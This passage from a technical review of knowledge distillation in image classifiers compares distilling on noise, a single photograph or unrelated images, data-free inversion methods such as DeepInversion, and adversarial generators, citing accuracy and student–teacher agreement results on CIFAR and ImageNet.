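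Noise was useless on ImageNet, where chance accuracy is 0.1%. Drawing new noise at every step did no better, so a lack of variety did not cause the failure. An equal blend of noise and the city crops gave 22.3% after 50 epochs, compared with 56.8% for the crops alone. If the ResNet-18 teacher used stored batch-normalization statistics, as such networks normally do, those statistics may explain part of the failure, since replacing them made distillation through noise work in other experiments.

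Asano and Saeed report that crops of the city photograph beat crops of 1,000 real ImageNet photographs, but their results support this only when the teachers differ. With a ResNet-50 as both teacher and student, the 1,000 photographs gave 50.9% after 50 epochs and the city photograph gave 45.6%. The city photograph came out ahead, at 56.8%, when its teacher was the ResNet-18. It is still surprising that one photograph came within about 5 points of 1,000 with the same teacher.

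Soft targets mattered more as the task got harder. When the student received only the teacher's hard label for each crop, its accuracy fell from 93.32% to 91.89% on CIFAR-10, from 68.69% to 60.75% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet. A crop of a shop sign has no correct label among the ImageNet categories, so most of what the student can learn about the teacher from it is in the full set of probabilities.

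Nine of the ten ImageNet categories where the student fell furthest behind its teacher were kinds of dog, with gaps of 20 to 34 points. The student's accuracy on a category was unrelated to how often the teacher put a crop in it. Balanced categories, which helped so much with noise, therefore seem to matter less when the images are rich and the targets are soft.

A student trained on one photograph reached 69% accuracy on 1,000 categories, while one trained on 68,000 food pictures reached only 30% on 37 breeds. The two experiments differ in several ways, and neither paper separates the effects. Asano and Saeed's best teacher was a small network, while Beyer and colleagues' was very large. Asano and Saeed's crops also covered a huge range of scales, and the single-photograph student learned breeds worst.

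### Does the student copy the function?

All these results are accuracies, which are a poor measure of fidelity. A teacher with 83.0% accuracy and a student with 82.31% could agree on as few as 65% of the test images.

Stanton and colleagues, working at the same time as Beyer and colleagues, tested many of the same techniques, including identical inputs for both networks, mixup and longer training. The students became more accurate, but their predictions remained far from the teacher's. A ResNet-50 student has the capacity to copy a ResNet-50 teacher exactly, but on ImageNet the two agreed on only 85.5% of test images, and the student was slightly more accurate (75.3% against 74.8%).

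One experiment on CIFAR-100 distilled a group of five ResNet-56 networks into one and compared many kinds of augmentation. Mixup at a temperature of 4 gave the highest fidelity, with 86% agreement between student and teacher, compared with 84.5% for plain crops and flips at the same temperature. Doubling the student's depth added only 2 to 3 points.

Stanton and colleagues also measured agreement on the transfer set itself, where the student learns from the teacher's answers. They wanted to test whether students fail to match their teachers only because the transfer set contains too few points of the function, in which case a wider set should solve the problem. With plain crops and flips, a ResNet-56 student matched its ResNet-56 teacher almost perfectly on the transfer set. Agreement there fell to 95% with 50,000 added images from a generator network trained on CIFAR-100. It was between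 80% and 90% with rotations, vertical flips or color changes alone, and 60% with all three together.

Yet the student trained with all three distortions agreed with the teacher on *test* images more often than some students that had fitted their transfer sets much better. Widening the transfer set thus supplies more points of the teacher's function but makes those points harder to fit. On CIFAR-100 the net gain in fidelity was small, and with images far from the real ones, such as noise, fidelity fell, as described in the first section.

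Distilling on real images that the teacher had not trained on did not make students match their teachers fully either. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained a group of teachers on one half and distilled students on either half. Students distilled on the other half agreed with the teachers more often than students distilled on the teachers' half, but were less accurate. Agreement reached only about 85% even when students used both halves.

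Beyer and colleagues attributed part of their method's long training time to optimization. An optimizer called Shampoo, which uses extra information about the curvature of the loss, reached in 1,200 epochs the accuracy that the usual optimizer, Adam, reached in 4,800. Even longer training seems unlikely to produce a faithful copy of the teacher. Stanton and colleagues' longest run, 5,000 epochs on CIFAR-100, left agreement between student and teacher at 83% on the transfer set. That run comes to about 2 million weight updates at their usual batch size. Beyer and colleagues' 9,600 epochs on ImageNet come to about 3 million, because each update used many more images. The networks and optimizers differ, so the comparison is rough, but a short schedule can't explain the disagreement.

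Stanton and colleagues found that two networks with identical weights can make different predictions if their batch normalization layers have accumulated different activation statistics.

### What passes from teacher to student

Some of the benefit of distillation on ordinary data may not depend on the particular teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text. In one control they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every category, which contain no information about any teacher. This control often produced the largest gains in accuracy. They conclude that distillation often acts as a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

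Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found a limit to that explanation by shrinking the student's dataset. With 10% of CIFAR-100, training on true labels gave 35.36% accuracy. Softening the labels by spreading a little probability evenly over the other categories added 0.38 points, and distillation added 25.46. With the full dataset, softening added 0.47 points and distillation added 2.12, so the teacher's information is easy to miss when the student has all the labels.

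Regularization can't explain the food and single-photograph results. Those students had no true labels, so training them on equal class probabilities for every input would have taught them only to guess.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) responds to the low fidelity figures. On familiar kinds of image, two independently trained networks agree at least 75% of the time, which leaves distillation little room to raise agreement. The researchers distilled teachers on ImageNet and then tested teacher and student on kinds of altered images that neither had trained on, such as pictures reduced to their edges. For one pair of networks, some distillation methods raised agreement on edge pictures from 12% to 30% or more. The student had picked up some of the teacher's behavior on inputs outside the transfer set, where that behavior had little to do with being right.

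The same holds for the teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared each student with controls that had not learned from the teacher, and measured agreement separately for images the teacher got right and images it got wrong. Where distillation clearly transferred something, it raised agreement most on the teacher's wrong answers. This is partly expected, because any competent network already shares most of the teacher's right answers and has little left to gain there. In adversarial tests, the students also reliably copied specific errors. In the main experiments, the students and controls all started from the teacher's initial weights, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the shared start contributed.

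## Training images reconstructed from the teacher's own statistics

A transfer set can also come from the teacher itself, through a procedure called inversion. Inversion keeps the teacher's weights fixed and adjusts an image's pixels by gradient descent until the teacher responds to the image in a chosen way, ideally as it responded to its training data. The student then trains on the finished images.

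The linear teacher from the first section, 2x₁ − x₂, illustrates inversion and its main difficulty. Suppose the input starts at (0, 0) and the output should be 5. The gradient of the loss ½(output − 5)² with respect to the input is (−10, 5), so one step of size 0.2 moves the input to (2, −1), where the output is 5. But (2.5, 0) and (0, −5) also give 5, and the loss is zero at all three inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier maps 3,072 input numbers to ten outputs, so a huge variety of images fit any chosen output, and many of them look like static. Inversion therefore needs further constraints on the image.

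### Saved activation records

Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, took those constraints from a summary of the teacher's activations on its training data, which they recorded after training and saved alongside the weights. Someone without the data could then start from Gaussian noise and adjust the pixels until the teacher's activations matched the summary.

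"Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks" reconstructs training images from several kinds of records of the teacher's activations. The simplest record holds the means and covariances of the logits. To make an image, the method draws a random set of logits from these statistics and optimizes the pixels to produce it. Too many different images fit the same logits, so the paper also tests recording the same statistics for every layer. The most detailed records treat the network as a graph and compress its activations with a Fourier-like transform, keeping only the largest coefficients, either for the whole network at once or for each pair of neighboring layers. These records preserve more of how units in different layers act together.

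On MNIST, a student with half as many filters as its LeNet-5 teacher reached 77.30% accuracy using the logit record, 85.61% using the all-layer record, 90.28% using the compressed record of the whole network, and 92.47% using its layer-pair version. Distillation on the real digits reached 98.91%. More detailed records helped, but balanced and augmented noise later reached 95.76% with the same kind of teacher and student and no record.

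They also tested a larger network on one yes-or-no attribute of celebrity faces. The student trained from the best record reached 77.56% accuracy, against 80.82% for the teacher. Distillation on the real faces reached only 69.53%, well below the 81.59% of a student trained on the true labels, so that baseline probably went wrong and is of little use for judging the records.

The bigger limitation is that someone has to prepare the record while the data is still available. For this reason, Fang and colleagues objected that the method is "not completely data-free".

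### Plausible outputs instead of records

Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, reconstructed images without using records. They optimized the images so that the teacher would give outputs it might plausibly give to real data, and they estimated those outputs from the weights of its last layer. The same group later ran the tests with noise and unrelated photographs.

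In that layer, each category has its own list of weights, and the category's logit is high when the incoming activations line up with the list. If the lists for cat and dog point in similar directions, activations that raise one logit tend to raise the other. The researchers measured this with

C(i, j) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

where wᵢ is the list for category i. They then rescaled each category's similarities to run from 0 to 1.

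These numbers became the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from it is a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose cat has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to dog and almost 0 to truck. The average draw is each number divided by their sum, or about 0.625 for cat, 0.375 for dog and 0 for truck. A scaling factor β multiplies all the parameters, and a smaller β makes draws vary more around that average. The cat probability has a standard deviation of 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.45 at β = 0.1, where most draws put nearly all the probability on one category. Nayak and colleagues made half of their images at each setting.

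For each draw, they started from a noise image and changed the pixels until the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, matched the draw. They called the results data impressions. An older method aimed to produce images that made the teacher completely certain of one category, and students trained on those images did much worse on all three datasets tested.

With data impressions, students reached 98.77% on MNIST, 79.62% on Fashion-MNIST and 69.56% on CIFAR-10. The group's later experiments used teachers with the same accuracies, so the results can be compared. On CIFAR-10, the student trained on data impressions scored about 2 points higher than one trained on balanced and augmented noise, but almost 10 points lower than one trained on house numbers and TinyImageNet. Optimizing images to produce plausible teacher outputs doesn't seem to constrain them nearly enough.

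Most of the reconstructed images look nothing like real CIFAR-10 photographs, although a few, made from sampled class probabilities that strongly favor one class, contain a visible bird, cat or car. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) still uses such images for purposes beyond distillation, including continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

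The method needs the teacher's weights to compute the similarities and carry gradients back to the pixels. A newer method, *ZOPGA-KD* (2026), only queries the teacher and reached 78.41% on the same CIFAR-10 task.

### The DeepInversion objective

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, noticed that many networks already contain an activation record, because their batch-normalization statistics come with the weights. Their method, DeepInversion, optimizes an image x toward a chosen category y by minimizing

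−ln p_y + a · TV(x) + b · ‖x‖ + c · F(x) + d · (1 − JS(p, q))

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities on x, q for the student's, and a, b, c and d are fixed weights.

The class loss, −ln p_y, is low when the teacher gives category y a high probability. It is 2.30 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.11 at 0.9.

Two image priors encode what photographs generally look like. The total variation, TV, measures how much the image differs from copies of itself shifted by one pixel, so it is large for static and small for smooth surfaces. The norm of the image, ‖x‖, penalizes extreme pixel values.

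The term F does the matching of means and variances:

F(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x) − σₗ²‖

The sums run over the layers. μₗ(x) and σₗ²(x) are the means and variances of layer l's units on the current batch of synthetic images, and μₗ and σₗ² are the stored ones. The unit in the section on noise had a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 on photographs, but a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on noise. If a layer consisted of that unit alone, the sums for a batch of noise would total |0 − 3| + |1 − 4| = 6. Gradient descent lowers this total by changing the images until the unit responds as it did to photographs. Raikwar and Mishra later fixed the same mismatch by changing the teacher's statistics to suit the noise instead.

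The last term favors images on which the student and teacher disagree, and Yin and colleagues use it only in an adaptive version of the method. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q. If both models give (0.9, 0.1), JS is 0 and the term is 1. If the student gives (0.5, 0.5), JS is 0.10 and the term falls to 0.90. Since the class loss still requires the teacher to confidently classify the images as y, the optimization moves toward images that the teacher classifies easily and the current student doesn't.

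In the CIFAR-10 experiments, an image goes through the following steps:

1. Its 3,072 numbers start as Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It gets a target category, say horse, and joins a batch of 256.
2. The batch runs through the teacher, and the program computes the loss.
3. The gradient passes back through the teacher to the pixels, and the optimizer changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone.
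4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 2,000 times.
5. The image joins the transfer set. The student trains on the teacher's full probabilities for it, so the label "horse" only served to make the image.

In the adaptive version, with the smaller of the two teachers, the process generates a new batch of images after every 50 student training steps. A full run produces roughly 256,000 images, about five times the size of the real training set.

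### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows the students' percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 as Yin and colleagues added terms to the loss. VGG-11 is an older convolutional network, used here with batch normalization. All students started from random weights.

| Loss | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss only | 13.55 | 13.45 | 13.61 |
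| With image priors | 36.59 | 39.67 | 29.98 |
| With matched means and variances | 84.16 | 83.82 | 91.43 |
| With disagreement | 90.78 | 90.36 | 93.26 |
| Teacher | 92.34 | 92.34 | 95.42 |

When images are generated with the class loss alone, the teacher classifies them as intended, but a student trained on them scores barely above chance. Matching the stored statistics as well adds 44 to 61 points to the student's accuracy. Rewarding disagreement between teacher and student adds another 2 to 7 points, and helps most where the student was furthest behind.

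The researchers chose the weights of the loss terms by searching for the highest student accuracy. Measuring accuracy presumably required real labeled images, which qualifies the claim that the method needs no data.

On ImageNet, the teacher was a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy, and the student had the same architecture but started from random weights. Yin and colleagues compared several transfer sets, including MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and images from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet.

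| Transfer set | Images | Training | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 90 epochs | 76.1 |
| MS COCO photographs | 127,000 | 90 epochs | 72.3 |
| BigGAN images | 215,000 | 90 epochs | 64.0 |
| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 90 epochs | 68.0 |
| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 250 epochs, with mixup | 73.8 |

Inverted images produced better students than images from a generator trained on the real data, but at equal training length they produced worse students than ordinary photographs from another dataset. The best accuracy, 73.8%, is about 3.5 points below the teacher's. It comes from the longer run with mixup, which the researchers did not repeat with the other transfer sets, so we can't compare it with results from those sets.

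Making 215,000 of these images took 2,800 hours on an NVIDIA V100, a data-center graphics processor of the time. Optimizing each image at half its width and height first, then enlarging it for a shorter second stage, cut this to about 260 hours. Taking 215,000 random crops of a street photograph requires very little computation by comparison.

### What the images show

The images reconstructed from networks trained on ImageNet contain recognizable objects, such as brown bears, volcanoes, cheeseburgers and trolleybuses. The surroundings often fit too, with clouds around a balloon and water around a catamaran. Other networks trained on ImageNet usually classify the images correctly, so their content is not peculiar to the network that produced them. A ResNet-18 assigned the intended category to 94.4% of the images made from a ResNet-50, and a VGG-11 did so for 80.1%. For images made with DeepDream,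 which uses only the class loss and the image priors, the figures were 28.0% and 6.7%.

Inverted images are synthetic but related to the task. The survey *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "data impressions" only for synthetic samples that look like the training data, and "alternative data" for any synthetic samples that can replace the training data in distillation. DeepInversion's images fit the definition of data impressions much better than most of the images for which Nayak and colleagues coined the term. Inversion is therefore a weak test of whether traits can pass from teacher to student through unrelated inputs, because a student that learns to recognize bears from synthetic pictures of bears is still learning from related inputs.

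Yin and colleagues report that the reconstructed images differ from even the nearest real images, and that their colors and backgrounds are simplified and rather alike. Some of their content also comes from incidental associations the teacher learned. In *Sparse Model Inversion*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out that if most waterbirds in the training data stood in front of water, reconstructed images of waterbirds may show water too. They warn that a student could learn the teacher's reliance on such backgrounds, though they did not measure whether this happens.

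### A summary of the training data

DeepInversion needs full access to the teacher because the gradient has to pass through its weights. It also needs the teacher's stored statistics. To measure how much real data would be needed to replace them, Yin and colleagues substituted means and variances computed from a few real CIFAR-10 images and distilled a VGG-11 as before.

| Source of the means and variances | Student (%) | Student, with disagreement term (%) |
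|---|---|---|
| 1 real image | 61.78 | 84.28 |
| 10 real images | 80.94 | 89.99 |
| 100 real images | 83.64 | 90.52 |
| 1,000 real images | 84.53 | 90.62 |
| Stored batch-normalization statistics | 84.44 | 90.68 |

The stored statistics are about as useful as 100 to 1,000 real images. They summarize the training data, like the records of Lopes and colleagues, except that common image networks save them automatically. "Data-free" here means that nobody has to hand over the training images, although the student still gets information about them through the statistics.

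In *Beyond Statistical Priors*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested which of the teacher's statistics matter by matching those of one block of the network at a time and distilling a student on the resulting images. Matching shallow blocks barely helped, while matching only the deepest block worked almost as well as matching all of them. The statistics of individual images from different categories overlapped in shallow blocks but formed separate clusters in deep ones. They infer that the statistics work mainly because the deep layers encode what kinds of object the training data contained, and much less because they encode textures.

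### Teachers that store no statistics

Vision transformers and some newer convolutional networks store no batch-normalization statistics, so the term F has nothing to match. Hu and colleagues drop F when they invert transformers, leaving only the class loss and a smoothness prior. This is close to the recipe that gave 30% to 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They found that the class loss shapes only part of such an image. When they optimized the patches that the teacher's attention marked as foreground, the loss fell from 10.78 to 0.12, but when they optimized only the background, it fell only to 10.69. Their method therefore discards the least attended patches as it optimizes the image, removing about 77% of all patches by the end. This made inversion 3.79 times faster on one large transformer.

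It also improved some of the students. With a small transformer teacher that scored 90.23% on CIFAR-10, the student reached 69.51% when trained on complete images and 90.08% on sparse ones. But these students had already trained on ImageNet, and the experiment trained only a new final layer. The teachers were fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained models, so teacher and student very likely shared most of their starting weights. The experiment shows that inverted images can teach a new last layer, which is much easier than teaching a whole network.

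He and colleagues tested the harder case, in which students learn from synthetic images alone. Their comparison on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, covers a ResNet teacher with batch normalization and three teachers without it: ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the vision transformers ViT and Swin. Each student is a smaller network of the same family as its teacher, and the numbers are accuracies in percent.

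| Method | ResNet | ConvNeXt | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 55.98 | 19.36 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| NAYER | 78.60 | 39.10 | 39.30 | 29.76 |
| He and colleagues | 83.08 | 83.40 | 71.16 | 71.00 |
| Student trained on real photographs | 84.72 | 86.27 | 83.20 | 88.30 |

DeepInversion nearly fails on transformers, scoring under 4% where chance is 1%. He et al. reran the older methods under their own recipe, which may explain why DeepInversion does so much worse here on a ResNet than in its original experiment with 1,000 categories. The recipe would not explain the drop from 56% on the ResNet to under 4% on transformers, because both results come from the same comparison.

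The two stronger methods in the table use information from outside the teacher, and both train a network to generate the images rather than optimizing each image separately. *NAYER*, by Tran, Le and colleagues (2023), gives its generator the category names, encoded by a language model so that "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "car". The generator needs 30 to 40 optimization steps per round on the CIFAR datasets, compared with 2,000 for a batch of DeepInversion images.

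He and colleagues go further by having a language model write 200 descriptions of each category, whose encodings steer every layer of the generator. Because objects in photographs tend to be near the center, a second constraint pushes the image regions that support the teacher's answer toward the middle. The student also learns to match the teacher's map of those regions. For a ViT teacher on CIFAR-10, the student reached 82.45% accuracy without any of these additions, 92.69% without the descriptions, and 93.91% with everything. The centering constraint and the map matching therefore account for most of the gain, and neither needs stored statistics or a language model.

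Full ImageNet has ten times as many categories as ImageNet-100. Tran and colleagues noted in 2023 that almost none of the leading methods reported results on it, because training took too long. DeepInversion reached 73.8% on full ImageNet, using a teacher with batch normalization and 140 synthetic images per category. Even with only 100 categories, the best method for transformer teachers in the 2026 comparison produced students that scored about 12 points (ViT) and 17 points (Swin) lower than those trained on real photographs.

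## Generators trained to find inputs where student and teacher disagree

DeepInversion optimizes each image separately, and disagreement between student and teacher is only one term in its loss. Two methods from 2019 made disagreement the whole objective and replaced the image-by-image search with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into an image in one pass. In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) trained a generator to produce images on which the student matches its teacher poorly, and trained the student on those images as the generator produced them. Fang and colleagues developed nearly the same method that year and named it Data-Free Adversarial Distillation.

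### The game and its training loop

The teacher T keeps its weights. The student S has weights θ, the generator G has weights φ, and z is a random vector. The objective is

min_θ max_φ E_z [ D( T(G(z; φ)), S(G(z; φ); θ) ) ]

D measures how far apart two outputs are, and E_z is the average over random vectors. The generator's updates increase this average, and the student's updates decrease it. The formula contains no real images or labels.

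Micaelli and Storkey use KL(teacher‖student) for D. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Start the student and the generator from random weights.
2. Draw a batch of random vectors, each with 100 numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and turn them into images with the generator.
3. Run the images through both networks and compute D. Take one gradient step on the generator's weights that raises D. The gradient passes back through both networks to the pixels, and from there into the generator.
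4. Hold the images fixed and take ten gradient steps on the student's weights that lower D.
5. Go back to step 2. The full run has 80,000 rounds for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for SVHN.

The student takes more steps than the generator so that it mostly matches the teacher on the current images before the generator has to find new ones where the two disagree. Fang and colleagues take five student steps per generator step, each on a new batch. They advise against many more because the images may be useless early in training, and a student that fits them too closely becomes biased.

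Micaelli and Storkey also ran a version small enough to plot, with two-number inputs and three categories, in which they adjusted the inputs directly instead of using a generator. The inputs started far from the real data and mostly moved along the decision boundaries, the lines where a network's top answer changes, because the student and teacher were most likely to disagree there. Once the two networks' boundaries lined up, some inputs left them and moved to isolated pockets of a category elsewhere.

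### One step in numbers

Suppose the generator makes an image for which the teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 ≈ 0.18

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At a temperature of 1, the gradient on the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, or (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If a step of size 1 changed the logits directly, the student's probabilities would become (0.515, 0.312, 0.173) and the divergence would fall to 0.07. A real step changes the weights, so it also moves the student's outputs on other images.

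When the student reaches (0.69, 0.205, 0.105), the divergence is about 0.00025 and the gradient is (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005), a thirtieth of what it was at the start. The generator's gradient also depends on the differences between the student's and teacher's probabilities, so it shrinks with them and is zero at perfect agreement. It then doesn't indicate which way to change the image, even if a small change would uncover a large disagreement.

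For this reason Fang and colleagues use the mean absolute error between the two networks' raw scores:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ |tᵢ − sᵢ|

The loss is the mean absolute difference between the teacher's and student's scores, (1/n) Σ|tᵢ − sᵢ|, where tᵢ and sᵢ are their scores for category i and n is the number of categories. Its slope with respect to each score is ±1/n, whether the gap between the two scores is 0.3 or 0.01. In a comparison of four losses on CIFAR-10, this one gave the most accurate student.

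The KL version also works, though. Micaelli and Storkey argue that the direction of the divergence is important. KL(teacher‖student) is large wherever the student gives almost no probability to an answer to which the teacher gives appreciable probability. The student therefore learns to spread its probability, and the generator can't easily find images on which the student is badly wrong. Reversing the divergence, or using the Jensen–Shannon version, made the student much less accurate. With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, Fang and colleagues report 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on CIFAR-100. Tran and colleagues list 93.32% and 67.74% for Micaelli and Storkey's method with the same pair. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter less than the argument about fading gradients suggests, at least for these networks.

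### Why chasing disagreement should copy the function

Since the whole input space is too large to sample, Fang and colleagues divide inputs into hard ones, where the student and teacher differ a lot, and easy ones. The average gap between the two networks over hard inputs is an upper bound on their average gap over all inputs, which the student should reduce.

For example, suppose 90 inputs have a gap of 0.1 and ten have a gap of 1. The average gap is 0.19 overall and 1 over the ten hard inputs. If training on those ten cuts their gap to 0.05, the other 90 become the hard inputs, and the generator has to switch to producing those.

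The argument depends on the generator always finding the hard inputs. A small network that follows gradients will miss some, and each student update can widen the gap on inputs the generator is not currently producing. Fang and colleagues say the game ideally ends when the student and teacher are functionally identical, but their students ended about 2 points below the teacher on CIFAR-10 and 10 points below it on CIFAR-100.

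The generator can also get too far ahead of the student. If the student learns slowly, the generator drifts toward abnormal images on which the networks differ wildly, and the transfer set changes abruptly. To counter this, Fang and colleagues have the generator maximize ln(D + 1) instead of D. The slope of this function is 1/(D + 1), so the generator slows down as D grows. They recommend this version for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image, and keep plain D for classification.

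### DAFL: the teacher as a fixed judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, had already trained a generator without data, but without a contest between student and generator. Their method, DAFL, adapts the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. Training a discriminator requires real images, so Chen and colleagues put the teacher in its place and kept it fixed. The generator's loss has three terms:

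- Confidence: the teacher should put nearly all its probability on one category for each image. The term is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and its own top answer.
- Activation: the teacher's last inner layer should respond strongly, because trained filters tend to respond more to real images than to random input.
- Balance: the teacher's probabilities, averaged over a batch, should be spread evenly over the categories. If the teacher's outputs for two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the highest possible entropy. If both outputs are (1, 0), the entropy is zero.

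None of these terms depends on the student, which Fang and colleagues criticize because the images can't adapt to what the student has yet to learn. They also argue that a classifier compresses an image into so few outputs that rules about those outputs give little information about the image.

Chen and colleagues tested the generator's three training terms separately and together on MNIST. A student trained on images from an untrained generator reached 88.01% accuracy. Training the generator for confidence alone lowered this to 78.77%, and training it for activation alone lowered it to 15.95%, because the images piled up in a few categories. Balance alone gave 88.14%, about the same as no training, since balanced images need not contain anything useful. Confidence and balance together gave 97.25%, and all three terms gave 98.20%, compared with 98.91% for the teacher. Nayak and colleagues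 later found the same sensitivity to uneven categories when they distilled on noise.

### Accuracy on digits and photographs

Fang and colleagues compared their method with DAFL and with students trained on real, related, unrelated and random images. For MNIST, the related images were house numbers and the unrelated ones were pictures of clothing. For the other datasets, the related images came from STL10, a set of everyday photographs, and the unrelated ones were street scenes from Cityscapes. Caltech101 is a set of photographs in 101 categories. All values are accuracies in percent.

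| Transfer set | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.7 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated images | 95.7 | 44.5 | 13.3 | 35.2 |
| Related images | 96.0 | 91.2 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| DAFL | 98.1 | 88.5 | 61.4 | failed |
| Disagreement generator | 98.3 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 73.5 |
| Real training images | 98.8 | 93.9 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Teacher | 98.9 | 95.5 | 77.5 | 76.6 |

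The generator beat unrelated images by 38 to 54 points on the three photograph tasks. It did about as well as related photographs, which someone who knew nothing about the teacher's task would not know to collect.

The comparison with DAFL is less secure. For the same kinds of network, Chen and colleagues report 92.22% on CIFAR-10 and 74.47% on CIFAR-100, the latter well above the disagreement generator's result. They trained for 2,000 epochs, while Fang and colleagues ran DAFL for 500 shorter epochs. DAFL's failure on Caltech101 may come from the batch size of 64, which is too small to include an image from each of the 101 categories, so the balance term can't balance the classes within a batch.

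Micaelli and Storkey used WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width. With a WideResNet-40-2 teacher that scored 94.73% on CIFAR-10, three students had these accuracies in percent:

| Student | Parameters | True labels, all images | Distillation, 200 real images per category | Generator, no real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16-1 | 0.2 million | 91.04 | 81.25 | 83.69 |
| WideResNet-40-1 | 0.6 million | 93.18 | 87.35 | 86.60 |
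| WideResNet-16-2 | 0.7 million | 93.97 | 86.39 | 89.71 |

For two of the three students, matching the accuracy reached with the generator would take more than 2,000 real images. All three were still 4 to 7 points less accurate than the same network trained on the full labeled set. The shallow, wide student did better than the deep, narrow one of similar size, and Micaelli and Storkey do not explain why. The students were also trained to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in an image the inner layers respond. Removing this term from the loss lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

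On SVHN the smallest student reached 94.06% accuracy, compared with 95.88% for distillation on all 73,257 real house-number images. SVHN is a fairer test of a data-free method than CIFAR-10, because Micaelli and Storkey chose the training settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them unchanged on SVHN. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, tuned DAFL's loss weights on 10,000 real MNIST images, which someone without the data could not do.

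### Matching the teacher between categories

Micaelli and Storkey also devised a test of fidelity near the decision boundaries:

1. Take a real test image that student and teacher put in the same category, say cat.
2. Pick another category, say truck, and change the pixels by gradient descent until the *student* moves toward "truck".
3. At each of 100 steps, record the probability of "truck" according to each network.
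4. Average the absolute difference between the two probabilities over all steps, all other categories and all test images.

The result, called the mean transition error, is 0 if the teacher's prediction always changes together with the student's. The comparison student learned from the same teacher by ordinary distillation on real images.

| Task | Student of the generator | Student of real images |
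|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

When an image was changed until the student trained on real images answered "truck", the teacher's probability of "truck" often stayed close to zero. When the same was done with the generator's student, the teacher's probability usually rose too. On SVHN, the student trained on real images was still the more accurate one, even though it matched the teacher less closely at the decision boundaries. Stanton and colleagues also found, using ordinary photographs, that the student that matches its teacher more closely is not always more accurate.

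The test follows paths that cross the student's boundaries and records the teacher's predictions, so it doesn't show whether changes that alter the teacher's prediction would also alter the student's. Its result also depends on the size and number of the steps, as Micaelli and Storkey point out. And the generator trained the student on images near the student's boundaries, the same region the test examines. Even so, these limits are unlikely to fully explain a gap of 0.09 against 0.64, which the student achieved without ever processing a real house number.

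### Images that nobody could name

The images in these experiments don't show recognizable objects. In Micaelli and Storkey's runs, they start as coarse, varied textures, and after about a tenth of the training most are fine, high-contrast patterns with little meaning to a person. The teacher still classifies them fairly confidently, giving its top category an average probability of 0.8, while the student's average is about 0.3. Both networks spread the images almost evenly over the categories, although the loss doesn't require this.

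The search for disagreement steers the generator away from the huge region of meaningless images, which would teach the student little about photographs. Micaelli and Storkey's CIFAR-10 networks, like the teachers in the earlier noise experiments, put most uniform noise in a few categories, here bird and frog. Since the teacher's answers hardly vary on such images, the student soon matches them, and the generator finds little disagreement there. Decision boundaries seem to be denser near real images, so the search leads toward those.

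Other experiments also show that recognizable content is unnecessary and may even be a drawback. *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) compares two ways of feeding the intended category into a generator. The method that produced strange images trained better students than the one that produced images with prominent features of the category.

An image that means nothing to a person can still contain a lot of information about the task. Micaelli and Storkey cite work by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that flip a classifier's answer. Ilyas and colleagues found that the patterns behind these changes, which people can't see, are enough to train a classifier that works on real photographs. Fang and colleagues also found structure in their generated segmentation images. In images generated for a teacher trained on road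 scenes, the teacher labeled traffic lights together with poles, as in real streets. A new student trained only on images from the finished generator scored 0.460 on the usual measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 0.535 for the student trained alongside the generator and 0.018 for a student trained on noise.

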